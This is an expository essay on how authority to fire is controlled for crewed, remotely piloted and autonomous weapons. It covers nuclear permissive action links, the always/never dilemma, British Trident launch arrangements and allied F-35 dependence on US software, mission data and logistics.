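# Human control over networked and autonomous weapons platforms

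## How a weapons platform is authorised to fire, and how that can fail

A weapons platform is anything that carries and launches weapons, such as a fighter aircraft, a drone, a warship or a battery of air-defence missiles. Armed forces need these platforms to fire when ordered, and only then. On a modern platform, much of this depends on software, stored data and radio links, so the crew, a distant headquarters, the manufacturer or an enemy with a jammer may each be able to affect what the weapon does. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

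Human control over these platforms has two parts. Negative control prevents the use of a weapon without authorisation, which is permission from someone entitled to give it, for stated targets, places and times. Positive control ensures that the weapon works once authorised. Measures that support one often interfere with the other.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people who warn about losing control seldom define it. They define it broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them through a loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides and intervenes. For weapons, control can be defined more narrowly as the ability to set what a system does, observe it and correct it in time. Any one of these abilities can be missing while the others remain. A gunner sets where a shell should land but cannot correct it afterwards,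 and a drone crew may still receive video from an aircraft that no longer receives their commands.

### One bomb from a crewed fighter

When a US fighter drops a guided bomb in support of troops on the ground, the permission starts with the president, as commander-in-chief, and the secretary of defense. They issue rules of engagement, which set when and within what limits forces may start or continue fighting, but they do not normally pick the target. Under US air-defence doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the secretary approves standing rules, and lower-level commanders may add rules for the mission if these comply with their superiors' rules and the law of war. Pilots usually find the resulting rules in the special instructions that come with the order assigning their flights. The rules may, for example, forbid firing at an aircraft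 beyond visual range or across a border. Separate arming orders govern when crews may load or arm munitions. Unit commanders keep the right of self-defence throughout.

Someone then has to approve the particular target. Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an undated US Air Force article about drone crews, describes the steps and stresses that crewed fighters and bombers follow the same ones. An air operations centre vets some targets before the strike. When a target turns up during the flight, the crew talks to a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air strikes on behalf of the troops below. The controller's commander works with a specialist who estimates the likely harm to civilians and buildings, and with a military lawyer who checks the strike against the law of armed conflict. The commander then asks the first one-star general in his chain of command for approval. If the general approves,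 the controller sends the crew a standard attack briefing and clears them to engage. The process takes from a few minutes to several hours, and the controller can still call off the attack after clearing it.

So far the chain has consisted of people talking to one another, partly over the command link, which carries orders to a platform and its data back. The remaining steps rely on circuits. The mission computer stores the target's position and calculates when to release the weapon. The pilot turns on the master arm switch, which makes the weapons circuits live, and presses the release button. Many weapons also need an electrical signal called release consent before they will accept a hazardous command such as arming the warhead, according to Tonex, a company that trains engineers on the interface. The bomb rack has its own safety interlock, which keeps arming separate from release so that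 one accidental movement should not drop the bomb. Under *MIL-STD-2088B*, a US military standard for such racks, moving the interlock to its armed position must neither open the latches that hold the bomb nor supply the power to open them.

These interlocks guard against accidents but don't check for an order, so the switches work the same way whether or not a general has approved firing. The pilot links the spoken part of the chain to the electrical part by hearing the clearance and acting on it.

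### The same strike from a drone

When the pilot moves from the aircraft to a ground station, the permissions stay the same, and the controller, the lawyer and the general do the same work. A US crew flying the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, and British crews add a mission intelligence coordinator, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2014).

The fighter's command link carried permission to fire to a pilot in the aircraft, but the Reaper's satellite link also carries the trigger pull, with a delay of 1.2 seconds according to Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper*. If the link fails, nobody can fire or abort, and the aircraft follows the lost-link routine that people programmed before takeoff.

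The British Reapers that AIN described typically stayed up for 16 hours, with crews at the controls for two hours at a stretch, so one flight would take about eight turns. The officers Thompson interviewed value this persistence because it lets them watch a target at length and make sure that it is hostile. They can also redirect a laser-guided missile after launch. The missile flies to the spot that the sensor operator marks, so if civilians appear, the operator can move the spot to empty ground.

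Having more time and more people watching does not guarantee a good outcome. AIN recounts a British Reaper strike in Afghanistan that also killed four civilians. The NATO-led force there investigated and concluded that the crew had followed established procedures and the rules of engagement. Unintended deaths can occur even when the authorisation process works as designed, so automation is not necessarily to blame for them.

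### What changes with an autonomous weapon

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to search a valley for an hour and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. Most of the same people take part, but they decide about different things.

| Step | Crewed fighter | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | People choose a particular object | People choose a particular object | People describe a class of objects; software picks the object |
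| Legal check and estimate of harm | Covers one target in one place | Covers one target in one place | Covers the class, the area and the period, before launch |
| Commander's approval | For this strike | For this strike | Once, for the whole mission |
| Final consent | Pilot in the cockpit | Pilot on the ground, through the link | Whoever activates the weapon |
| Late correction | Controller calls the pilot | Controller calls the crew, who need a working link | Only with a working link and a supervisor who has time to act |

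The general can approve the valley, the hour and the type of radar, but not the individual radar, since nobody yet knows which ones are there. The lawyer has the harder job because she must judge the harm around every spot where the weapon might find a match, rather than around one known spot. That includes a spot beside a school where somebody parks a radar twenty minutes after launch. The pilot now consents earlier, when the weapon is activated, and nobody takes a last look at the actual target.

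How much this matters depends on the task. A last look could catch few mistakes when a weapon spends an hour over open sea, where only warships carry the radar in question, but many more when it spends a week over a city. Diplomats and lawyers debate where to draw the line using the term "meaningful human control", a contested standard for how much human understanding and influence the use of force requires.

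### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand classifies these arrangements by the person's role in the loop of detecting, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody approves the individual attack or can stop it. The labels describe an arrangement at a given moment more than a type of machine. A crew can switch a battery between arrangements by changing a setting, and a supervised weapon that keeps attacking after its link to the supervisor fails is then operating with humans out of the loop.

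Air defence has similar levels of control, but they apply between a headquarters and its firing units instead of between people and machines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three modes. Under centralised control, a unit must ask its headquarters for permission to engage each track, which is the digital record of one object in the sky. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the unit and steps in only in exceptional cases, such as to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two units from firing at the same target. "Autonomous" operations begin when a unit has lost all communications with its headquarters, and its commander then takes full responsibility under the orders already in force. The word "autonomous" in a military document can therefore describe a human commander who is cut off from superiors, rather than a machine that picks targets.

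A person on the loop also needs a weapon that still responds to commands, so supervision of a shot ends at launch if the missile cannot be stopped in flight. American air defenders have two orders for stopping. "Cease engagement" halts the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in flight continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is an emergency order under which units must also prevent those missiles from intercepting, if that is technically possible.

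### Weapons control status

Air defenders often have too little time to ask for permission to fire, so their commanders grant some of it in advance through a weapons control status, a standing order for a given area and period. Under weapons hold, units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it. Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may also fire at targets they have identified as hostile, but not at unknown aircraft. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, including unknown aircraft.

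Commanders can set one status for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles, or different ones in neighbouring blocks of airspace. US forces generally announce the status by voice and text chat, not over the data links that carry the tracks. As a standing exception, a unit under tight or free may normally engage a missile that directly threatens it, "friend or foe".

How far down commanders delegate the authority to decide on a particular shot depends largely on how much time there is to respond. Against cruise missiles and drones, they delegate it to the lowest-level short-range units, and against ballistic missiles, to individual missile batteries. Against enemy aircraft, a sector commander or higher normally keeps it. The interceptors that defend the American homeland against ballistic missiles are an exception, because the authority to fire them originates with the president.

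These controls all depend on identification. US doctrine separates the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit a weapon against it (such as by sending a fighter towards it or having a battery follow it) and the authority to engage. Permission to commit does not include permission to fire. But an order to fire only at hostile tracks is only as reliable as the label "hostile", which some systems, including Aegis warships and the Patriot missile battery, can assign automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that this saves work and time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection for the enemy. A crew under weapons tight can therefore obey its orders and still shoot down a friendly aircraft because a computer mislabelled it.

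### Four ways force can escape authority

"Loss of control" has several meanings in this field. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed how several safety-critical industries use the term. They found that defence documents use it for an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, interference with command and control, and even the theft of information. In aviation it can refer to a remote pilot being unable to command the aircraft. Chin and colleagues propose asking who is in control, and at what level, because one party may have control when another has lost it. Asking this distinguishes four cases that are otherwise easy to confuse.

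A person who holds a weapon can use it without orders. A fighter pilot has a loaded aircraft and working switches. Training, discipline and the prospect of a court martial keep him from firing without orders. His commanders have told him what to do and may be watching him on radar, but they cannot stop him in time.

A state can use weapons it owns against the wishes of whoever supplied them. The government decides, a commander approves and a pilot fires, so the owner's chain of authorisation works as intended. The objection comes from outside that chain, from a foreign government or a company that provides software, spare parts or communications. The supplier sees the attack as a loss of control over force it made possible, whereas the owner would see it as a loss of control if the supplier could prevent the attack. A kill switch would disable the weapon remotely and at once, while withholding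 support gradually makes it less usable. Neither gives the supplier the authority to choose what the weapon attacks.

A weapons platform can attack something that nobody chose, even when everyone has acted within their orders and no intruder is involved. The software may match the wrong object to the description people gave it, or it may correctly match an object to a careless description. In both cases, people authorised a kind of attack, and the platform carried out one they would have refused had they foreseen it.

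Finally, an outsider can reach the platform through its network. To take over a drone and direct its flight, an intruder must send commands that it will accept. Cutting it off from its crew may only require drowning out the signal with noise. The drone then follows its lost-link behaviour, which may bring it home, crash it or, on some weapons, let it finish the attack.

### Why a safeguard against one may not help with another

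A code lock prevents a crew without the code from firing a weapon. It does not stop a government that holds the codes, even if the supplier opposes that government's war, and it does not affect which object the software selects once someone has entered the code.

Some safeguards create new vulnerabilities. For example, a supplier might build a remote off switch into the aircraft it exports, so that no customer can use them in a war the supplier opposes. The switch needs an onboard receiver that acts on outside messages, and an enemy who learned to forge those messages could ground the customer's whole fleet at the start of a war. The customer therefore has a strong reason to find and remove the receiver, and the supplier has little control if the customer can do so.

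The worst conflict is between guarding against software errors and guarding against jamming. If a person must approve every attack over the link, they might catch a software mistake, but the enemy can stop every attack by breaking the link. Designers can let the weapon complete its attack alone once the signal is lost, but then nobody can catch its mistakes during heavy jamming and confusion, when they seem most likely. Removing the link entirely keeps intruders out more thoroughly, but nobody can then call the weapon back.

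Moving the decision up or down the hierarchy also involves a trade-off. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, centralised control reduces the chance of shooting at friendly aircraft, while decentralised control makes it more likely that hostile aircraft are hit as soon as they come within range. When many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, some possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, commanders may have to accept less reliable identification and more danger to their own side in order to stop them all.

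That choice is a trade-off between negative and positive control. For nuclear weapons it is called the always/never dilemma, because the weapon must always work when ordered and never work otherwise. A lock that stops a disobedient crew from firing will also stop an obedient crew whose code has not arrived.

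## Nuclear weapons: code locks against use without orders

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, mainly because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. In a war, allied pilots and missile crews would have delivered some of them. American custodians, often on an ally's base, were supposed to hold the weapons until the president released them.

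President John F. Kennedy worried from his first months in office that nuclear weapons might be used without orders. FAS's *NSAM List*, a catalogue of his national security orders, includes an April 1961 order on protecting the weapons in Europe against unauthorised use. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law". He and his adviser McGeorge Bundy sent no more weapons to allies until plans for the locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that a mentally ill person might try to fire one.

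Congress's atomic energy committee also feared that American front-line commanders would fire on their own decision if a stronger conventional force overran them, according to the Archive's history as reprinted by OpEdNews. A State Department official named Pender similarly complained that two papers on the subject left him with the feeling that units in the field would use the weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president.

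### What Kennedy ordered

In June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether for allied or American forces. Attached was a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might achieve, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. stop a single mentally disturbed person;
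2. meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. prevent American or allied units from firing without permission in a crisis or in battle;
4. keep a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already dealt with the first, at least in part. The last was not yet feasible, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

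Wiesner gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that stood on alert, and would have taken until June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which included even the bombs on American carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected it to take until August 1964, and it cost about $23 million. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

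At first, bombs and longer-range missiles would get a simple electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Crews would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes designed to destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that had little room for a lock and that troops might take close to the front.

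He also warned Kennedy that a weapon would not work if its number did not arrive from headquarters. To address this, he proposed that commanders could, if necessary, give the number to the American custodian on the spot. The weapons would then be as ready as before, but under no more control than before. The protection therefore depended as much on who held the number as on the lock.

### From combination locks to codes that disable the weapon

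The details of modern PALs are secret, but public histories agree on the broad sequence.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Early combination locks | Three numbers, later five | Later versions let two people hold part of the code each |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; crews entered the code with a portable device |
| Category B | Four digits | Crews could also enter the code through a cable, which suited weapons on aircraft |
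| Category C | Six digits | Locked up after a limited number of wrong tries |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepted several codes, including one for training and one to disable the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Disables the weapon after repeated wrong tries |

Early locks blocked a socket, a circuit or access to a control panel, so a skilled thief with enough time might have worked around them. Designers later buried parts of the lock deep inside the weapon. Some versions also encrypt information the weapon needs to detonate properly, so it still cannot fire as designed if the lock is cut out. In a talk, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared the difficulty of bypassing a PAL to that of removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

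The locks spread slowly. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that various short-range weapons still lacked them. In 1981 about half the US stockpile still had only mechanical locks, and the Navy finished fitting its weapons with code locks in the mid-1990s. Military leaders had resisted the locks from the start, fearing a loss of independence and a malfunction in a crisis.

### Locks, accident protection and the second person

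People often confuse PALs with "strong links" and "weak links", which protect against accidents. U.S. Air Force rules have one standard for preventing deliberate arming or launch without orders and another for preventing inadvertent arming or launch. A PAL serves mainly the first. A strong link is a rugged barrier that isolates the firing circuits until it receives a particular pattern of signals that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, built to fail early in a fire. If a bomber burns on the runway, the weak link should fail while the strong link still holds, leaving the bomb unable to detonate.

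These parts do little against a disobedient crew, who can use the proper equipment to send the proper signals. A code lock would be poor protection in a fire if the heat could melt a path around it.

The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the purpose of the two-person rule as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. Designers of the Titan II missile enforced the rule physically by requiring two keys to be turned at the same time and placing the switches too far apart for one person to reach both, as Wellerstein notes in *Two-man rule* (2018). The rule protects against one person who has gone mad or changed sides, but not against two people who agree to act together.

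The Pentagon calls all the measures against deliberate misuse "use control". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines this as measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so the term covers both positive and negative control. A lock that delays unauthorised use by only a few hours may be good enough if troops can recover the weapon in that time.

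### The always/never dilemma in numbers

The political scientist Peter Feaver coined the term "always/never dilemma", according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which another political scientist, Scott Sagan, says that "always" required American commanders to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year and under every conceivable circumstance. Sagan thinks it was impossible to meet both the "always" and the "never" demands.

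A code lock makes unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon less likely, but it can also block authorized use. As a hypothetical example, suppose a weapon has a random six-digit code and locks up after five wrong tries. With a million possible codes, a thief who tries five has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting in. Suppose also that, in a war, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the valid code doesn't reach the crew in time, perhaps because the headquarters that held it has been destroyed. The crew is then 4,000 times as likely to lack the code as the thief is to guess it.

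The lock can still be worth having, because the chance of a correct guess matters only if someone tries to fire without orders, and the chance of a failed delivery matters only if someone gives an order. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attempt that would succeed without a lock, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real order to fire. The lock cuts the yearly risk of unauthorised use from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 million, but creates a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance that the president orders the crew to fire and they can't. On these figures, the lock prevents about 500 unauthorised uses for each authorised one that it blocks, so it is worth having unless a failure to fire on orders is more than 500 times as bad as a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered.

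The answer is different for a submarine. No ally or thief can easily reach its missiles, and a rogue captain would need help from many of the crew, so the yearly chance of a successful unauthorised launch might be 1 in 100,000. After a surprise attack on the capital, the code might fail to arrive half the time. If the yearly chance of a launch order is still 1 in 1,000, the lock would block 50 authorised launches for each unauthorised one it prevents.

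A longer code hardly changes either result. Twelve digits would cut the thief's chance of guessing the code to 1 in 200 billion, but he would probably do better to get it from someone who has it. If ten people hold the code and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving it away, the chance of a leak is about 1 in 1,000, or 200 times the chance of guessing six digits. Commanders can make delivery more reliable by storing the code in more places, but then more people can leak it. Two routes that each fail 1 time in 50 would both fail 1 time in 2,500 if they were independent, but in a nuclear war the same attack could destroy both.

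Limiting the number of tries also has a drawback. If a frightened crew with the right code mistypes it too many times, the lock will disable the weapon, just as it would for thieves.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Kennedy's 1962 order on code locks covered only weapons for NATO commands, which left out Minuteman, the missile that made up most of the American land-based force. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision about Minuteman until they had a report on whether locks were feasible.

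According to the National Park Service, Bruce Blair was an Air Force launch officer in the early 1970s, in charge of ten Minuteman missiles with backup responsibility for forty more. He later became a prominent critic of nuclear launch procedures. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair alleged that the Air Force had defeated the purpose of the locks by setting every code to 00000000. He argued that the service worried more about obstacles to a prompt launch than about an unintended one, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). When a congressional committee asked about the allegation, the military replied that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

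Enabling a missile unlocks it so that it will accept a launch command. Blair (2015) answered the denial with the Air Force's own documents. According to a technical manual in force in June 1973, eight thumbwheel switches on the enabling panel were set to 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist had a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. A March 1978 checklist included a step for entering a code, and Blair found no earlier reference to unlock codes in the series, which began in 1962.

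He also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. The command, which ran the missiles, wanted to save money by using fewer crews. It planned to let one of the two officers sleep on duty to make up for the extra shifts. To do this safely, it had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre. Crews would instead receive the code as part of the launch order.

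That history is better evidence than the picture of the zeros because it records that the code had been in the launch centre all along. It is less certain that the zeros were the code. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the zeros may have been a neutral setting, with the real code stored in the equipment. In that case the Air Force's denial could be literally true, but Blair would still be right on the more important point that before 1977 crews could unlock their missiles without receiving a secret code from outside.

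In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Bellovin argues that Blair confused PALs with "use control systems". The Minuteman panel did control the missile's response to a launch command and was not a lock inside the warhead. But this distinction affects what to call the device more than whether a crew could have launched without orders.

Even with the code set to zeros, one person could not launch the missiles, because two officers still had to turn their keys and a second launch centre had to join in. Commonplace Facts (2020) quotes a reply from the military saying that a launch still requires commands from two separate centres, as well as an unlocking step with codes that the centres do not store. Blair objects that the Air Force described the later procedure to Congress without mentioning the change in 1977. He also writes that crews had been sleeping on duty for years, against the rules.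 If so, the two-person rule was weaker than it looked during the years when it had to make up for the lack of a secret code.

### Permission given in advance

A code that only the president can release is useless if the president is dead. Blair (2014), reviewing a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes secret American studies that all concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Schlosser also obtained papers in which successive presidents gave senior commanders authority to launch under stated conditions. Under this arrangement, called pre-delegation, the president authorises an attack in advance without knowing exactly when or how a commander will use the permission.

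An officer who fires under such an instruction is authorised as long as its conditions hold, so pre-delegation does not breach negative control as a mutiny would. But the officer has to judge whether the conditions hold, perhaps with dead phone lines and false reports of explosions, and also needs the codes to unlock the weapon. The further down a president delegates, the more people must be able to unlock the weapons. In an essay for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Arceneaux argues that states which delegate to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endanger strategic stability, the ability to get through a crisis without using nuclear weapons.

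### Britain's submarines

Britain has no such locks on its Trident missiles, which are its only nuclear weapons. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that a submarine must carry everything it needs to fire, because an attack may leave nobody to send a code. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, but in a crisis he or she may name deputies who would make the decision if the prime minister died. Each prime minister also writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government and its communications. The captain may open it only after a long series of checks.

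The prime minister's order normally goes out as an encoded message, which two operators handle at every stage. On board, two officers other than the captain decode and authenticate it, using separate sets of cryptographic material. On American missile submarines, the crew also needs a key from a safe that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order. British submarines do not have this physical barrier to firing without an order.

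When the BBC reported on this in 2007, the Ministry of Defence replied that PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" because a launch requires key people from a crew of 150 to work together, according to Space Daily's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). The Royal Navy had earlier objected that locks would imply distrust of its officers, according to the WSWS (2007), a socialist news site that relayed the BBC's findings. The Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs had no code either, and until 1998 crews armed them with a key like a bicycle lock key, according to the BBC report quoted in Schneier's *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (2007).

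The ministry's argument is reasonable in the case of a captain who openly announces that he is going to start a war. It is weaker in the case of a false order that most of the crew believe is real, because the sailors who prepare the missiles depend on the few who read the message. A large crew is good protection only if enough of its members can notice that something is wrong. The main argument for doing without locks is that the code might not arrive, as in the submarine example above.

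This arrangement applies only to Britain's own weapons. In July 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that American nuclear weapons carried by British aircraft would remain under US authorisation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). NATO's nuclear planning group would also have to agree to the mission, and the prime minister would have to authorise the use of the British planes. Either government could therefore prevent the attack.

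### What a code cannot check

A lock can prevent a country from firing weapons it possesses. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not use it, because Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Countries may distrust foreign locks for the same reason. When the United States considered offering PAL technology to Pakistan, the Pakistanis feared that it would contain a hidden kill switch. Foreign buyers of American aircraft have the same suspicion.

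However, a valid code opens the lock whether the president orders a strike in retaliation or in anger. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013) makes the president the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons. Blair, in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), called for major changes to restrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. A better lock would not restrain such a president, because he is entitled to release the code.

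The people who carry out an order can refuse it, but they might refuse a lawful order that the government is counting on. In a reply to Gower's article, Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command of a submarine armed with Polaris, Trident's predecessor, wrote that he and his fellow commander had agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and wrote that it left "a gaping hole" in British and NATO security. Forsyth's private condition might have stopped a catastrophic mistake or a lawful order, and the prime minister had no way of knowing that the condition existed.

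The two men also disagree about how much a captain should have to know. In *Nuclear Submarines* (2020), the defence minister Heappey set out the government's position that legal advice contributes to the prime minister's decision and the captain confirms that the order is authentic. Forsyth replies that the law of war also makes the captain responsible for the attack, although he may not know what the target is or how many civilians live near it.

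Authenticating a British firing message lets officers confirm that they have the right plan, because the message contains designators for the targets the prime minister has approved, but it does not let them confirm that the plan is a good one. An order to an autonomous weapon would let them confirm even less, since it would not name the particular target. Requiring separate human consent before an uncrewed aircraft releases a weapon can close this gap only if the person consenting can see what the software has chosen.

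## The F-35: how American software and data limit its other owners

Several allied governments that own the F-35 worry that the United States could stop them from using it, even though its conventional bombs do not have the code locks fitted to American nuclear bombs for allied aircraft. The F-35 Lightning II is a single-seat stealth fighter, with a shape and coatings that make it hard to find with radar. Lockheed Martin builds it in the United States, and sixteen armed forces were flying more than 1,100 of them by March 2025, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025).

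The Dutch government owns its F-35s, and Dutch pilots fly them on its orders, but American agencies and companies supply the software, much of the data and many of the parts. The table gives rough estimates of what an owner would lose if the United States withheld each of these.

| Withheld | An attack tonight | A war lasting months |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | No effect on most jets | Faults stay unfixed; no new weapons |
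| Mission data updates | Little effect, unless the enemy has just changed its radars | Jets recognise fewer threats and mislabel more |
| Logistics network | No effect | Manual records; spare parts harder to order |
| Encryption keys | Little effect while the current keys last | Loss of shared data links and of the military satellite-navigation signal |
| Spare parts and repairs | No effect | Fewer jets fit to fly each month |

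### Flight and mission software

The F-35 runs on more than eight million lines of code. The flight software moves the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick. The mission software combines what the radar, cameras and antennas detect into one picture, and manages the weapons and radios. Both run on the aircraft's own computers, so they keep working if updates stop. The Aviationist compares the jet to a smartphone that still makes calls years after its last update but gradually stops being useful for much else.

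The F-35 can evidently still be used in war after about three years without a software upgrade, as the American fleet has shown by accident. *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), states that no new combat capability reached the squadrons in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The developers had planned to release one software version in March 2023 after three rounds of revision, but it needed at least thirteen and was still not in service when the fiscal year ended. The version before it dated from May 2022. The United States nevertheless sent F-35s on missions over Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) noted.

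A foreign owner without support would be worse off than those American squadrons, which could at least expect an urgent fix if they found a dangerous fault. DOT&E found that the mission systems are sometimes so unstable that the pilot has to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. An owner cut off from Lockheed Martin could not get such faults fixed or add new weapons that require code changes.

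A software freeze usually takes effect slowly, but the newest jets are an exception. The software for their more powerful computers has been so troublesome that the developers switched off some combat functions that older jets already had, so that the services could at least accept the aircraft. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 jets with the new computers, but the US services had yet to receive one ready for combat. If a customer lost American support while its jets were in this condition, they could do little more than fly.

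### Mission data files and the laboratories in Florida

A combat aircraft uses a mission data file to recognise threats and emitters, which are objects that give off radio energy, such as radars. When a ground radar sweeps across an F-35, the jet's antennas measure the signal and its software looks for a match in the file. If it finds one, the pilot learns what kind of radar it is and which missiles probably go with it. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in The Aviationist, says the file lets the jet identify targets while transmitting very little itself. The file also contains models of enemy radars, which the planning software uses to work out the "blue line", the route on which the enemy is least likely to detect the aircraft.

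If the United States stopped supplying new files, the one already on the jet would keep working until the enemy changed something. That might take months in peacetime, but Sweetman says updates have to be rapid and frequent in a war. An enemy could make part of the file obsolete on the first night of a war by switching to radar settings it had kept secret.

A pilot with an outdated mission data file can still drop bombs, but is more likely to miss a threat or mistake one emitter for another. If a supplier withheld mission data to restrain a war, the war could therefore continue much as before, with pilots less able to identify what they were shooting at.

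Most of the dependence comes from where the mission data files are made. According to posts by Sweetman reproduced in TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, Britain asked for its own laboratory, asked again in 2006 and received a definite refusal in 2009. In 2016 an American official told Air Force Reserve Command that the partner countries could not create mission data themselves. They work instead at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, under rules set out in the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*. The supported countries pay the whole cost. They may not run independent tests outside the continental United States, and only US citizens may perform certain functions.

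Countries have very different shares in this work. The same source lists 40 British and 20 Australian military personnel alongside 30 Americans in one laboratory, and 8 Italians and 7 Norwegians alongside 35 Americans in another. A third laboratory, with 40 Americans and no foreign staff, serves every other country. Belgium and Poland, which rely on the third, are in a weaker position than Britain, whose personnel do much of its programming.

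Allied staff have since learned to do more. Italy completed its first file "on its own", according to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*, though it did so as a member of the American complex. Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* describes how the British-Australian-Canadian laboratory has become a squadron in its own right. In May 2026 an American electronic warfare squadron took over support for the allies, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026), but the work stayed at Eglin.

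After a break with Washington, the British specialists could return home with their skills but without the test rigs, which feed simulated radar signals to real aircraft electronics. They might be able to write a new file but have no good way to check it before a pilot's life depended on it.

### Can the jet take off without its logistics network?

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) is the ground network that tracks the condition of each F-35's parts, orders spares, records maintenance and helps plan missions. The Pentagon is replacing it with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). A common claim is that the jet can't fly without them. Defense-Aerospace's *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations* makes this claim ("No network, no flight-clearance") and asserts that a jet must log in to ALIS before and after every sortie.

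The evidence suggests that an F-35 squadron could keep flying for a time without a connection to ALIS, the aircraft's logistics system. Defense News' *Could connectivity failure ground F-35?* (2016) explained that each squadron's ALIS server reports to a national server, which reports to a single global one. A Lockheed Martin manager said that a squadron can work offline for about 30 days, storing its data and uploading it once the connection returns. General Ellen Pawlikowski, who ran the US Air Force's supply and maintenance command, said that she did not need ALIS to fuel the plane, fly it or replace a part if she had the spare. But she would eventually have to record the parts she had used in ALIS so that replacements would be sent.

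The 30-day figure is how long a squadron's server can store data and how long Pentagon officials thought the fleet should be able to operate offline. It is not a countdown after which the jet locks itself, as people sometimes assume. In the programme office's worst case, squadrons would go back to tracking maintenance by hand, as they do with older aircraft.

The Government Accountability Office, which does audits for the US Congress, warned in *F-35 Sustainment* (2016) that ALIS's central servers had no backup and that a failure "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline". Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who headed the programme, said there was "absolutely" no truth in the idea that losing the connection could ground the fleet. *F-35 Chief*, by POGO, a watchdog group critical of Pentagon spending, noted that he had recently called ALIS "the brains and blood" of the weapon. Bogdan had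 a reason to praise ALIS when defending its cost and to play it down when auditors found a weakness. Neither side described a lock that would keep the engine from starting.

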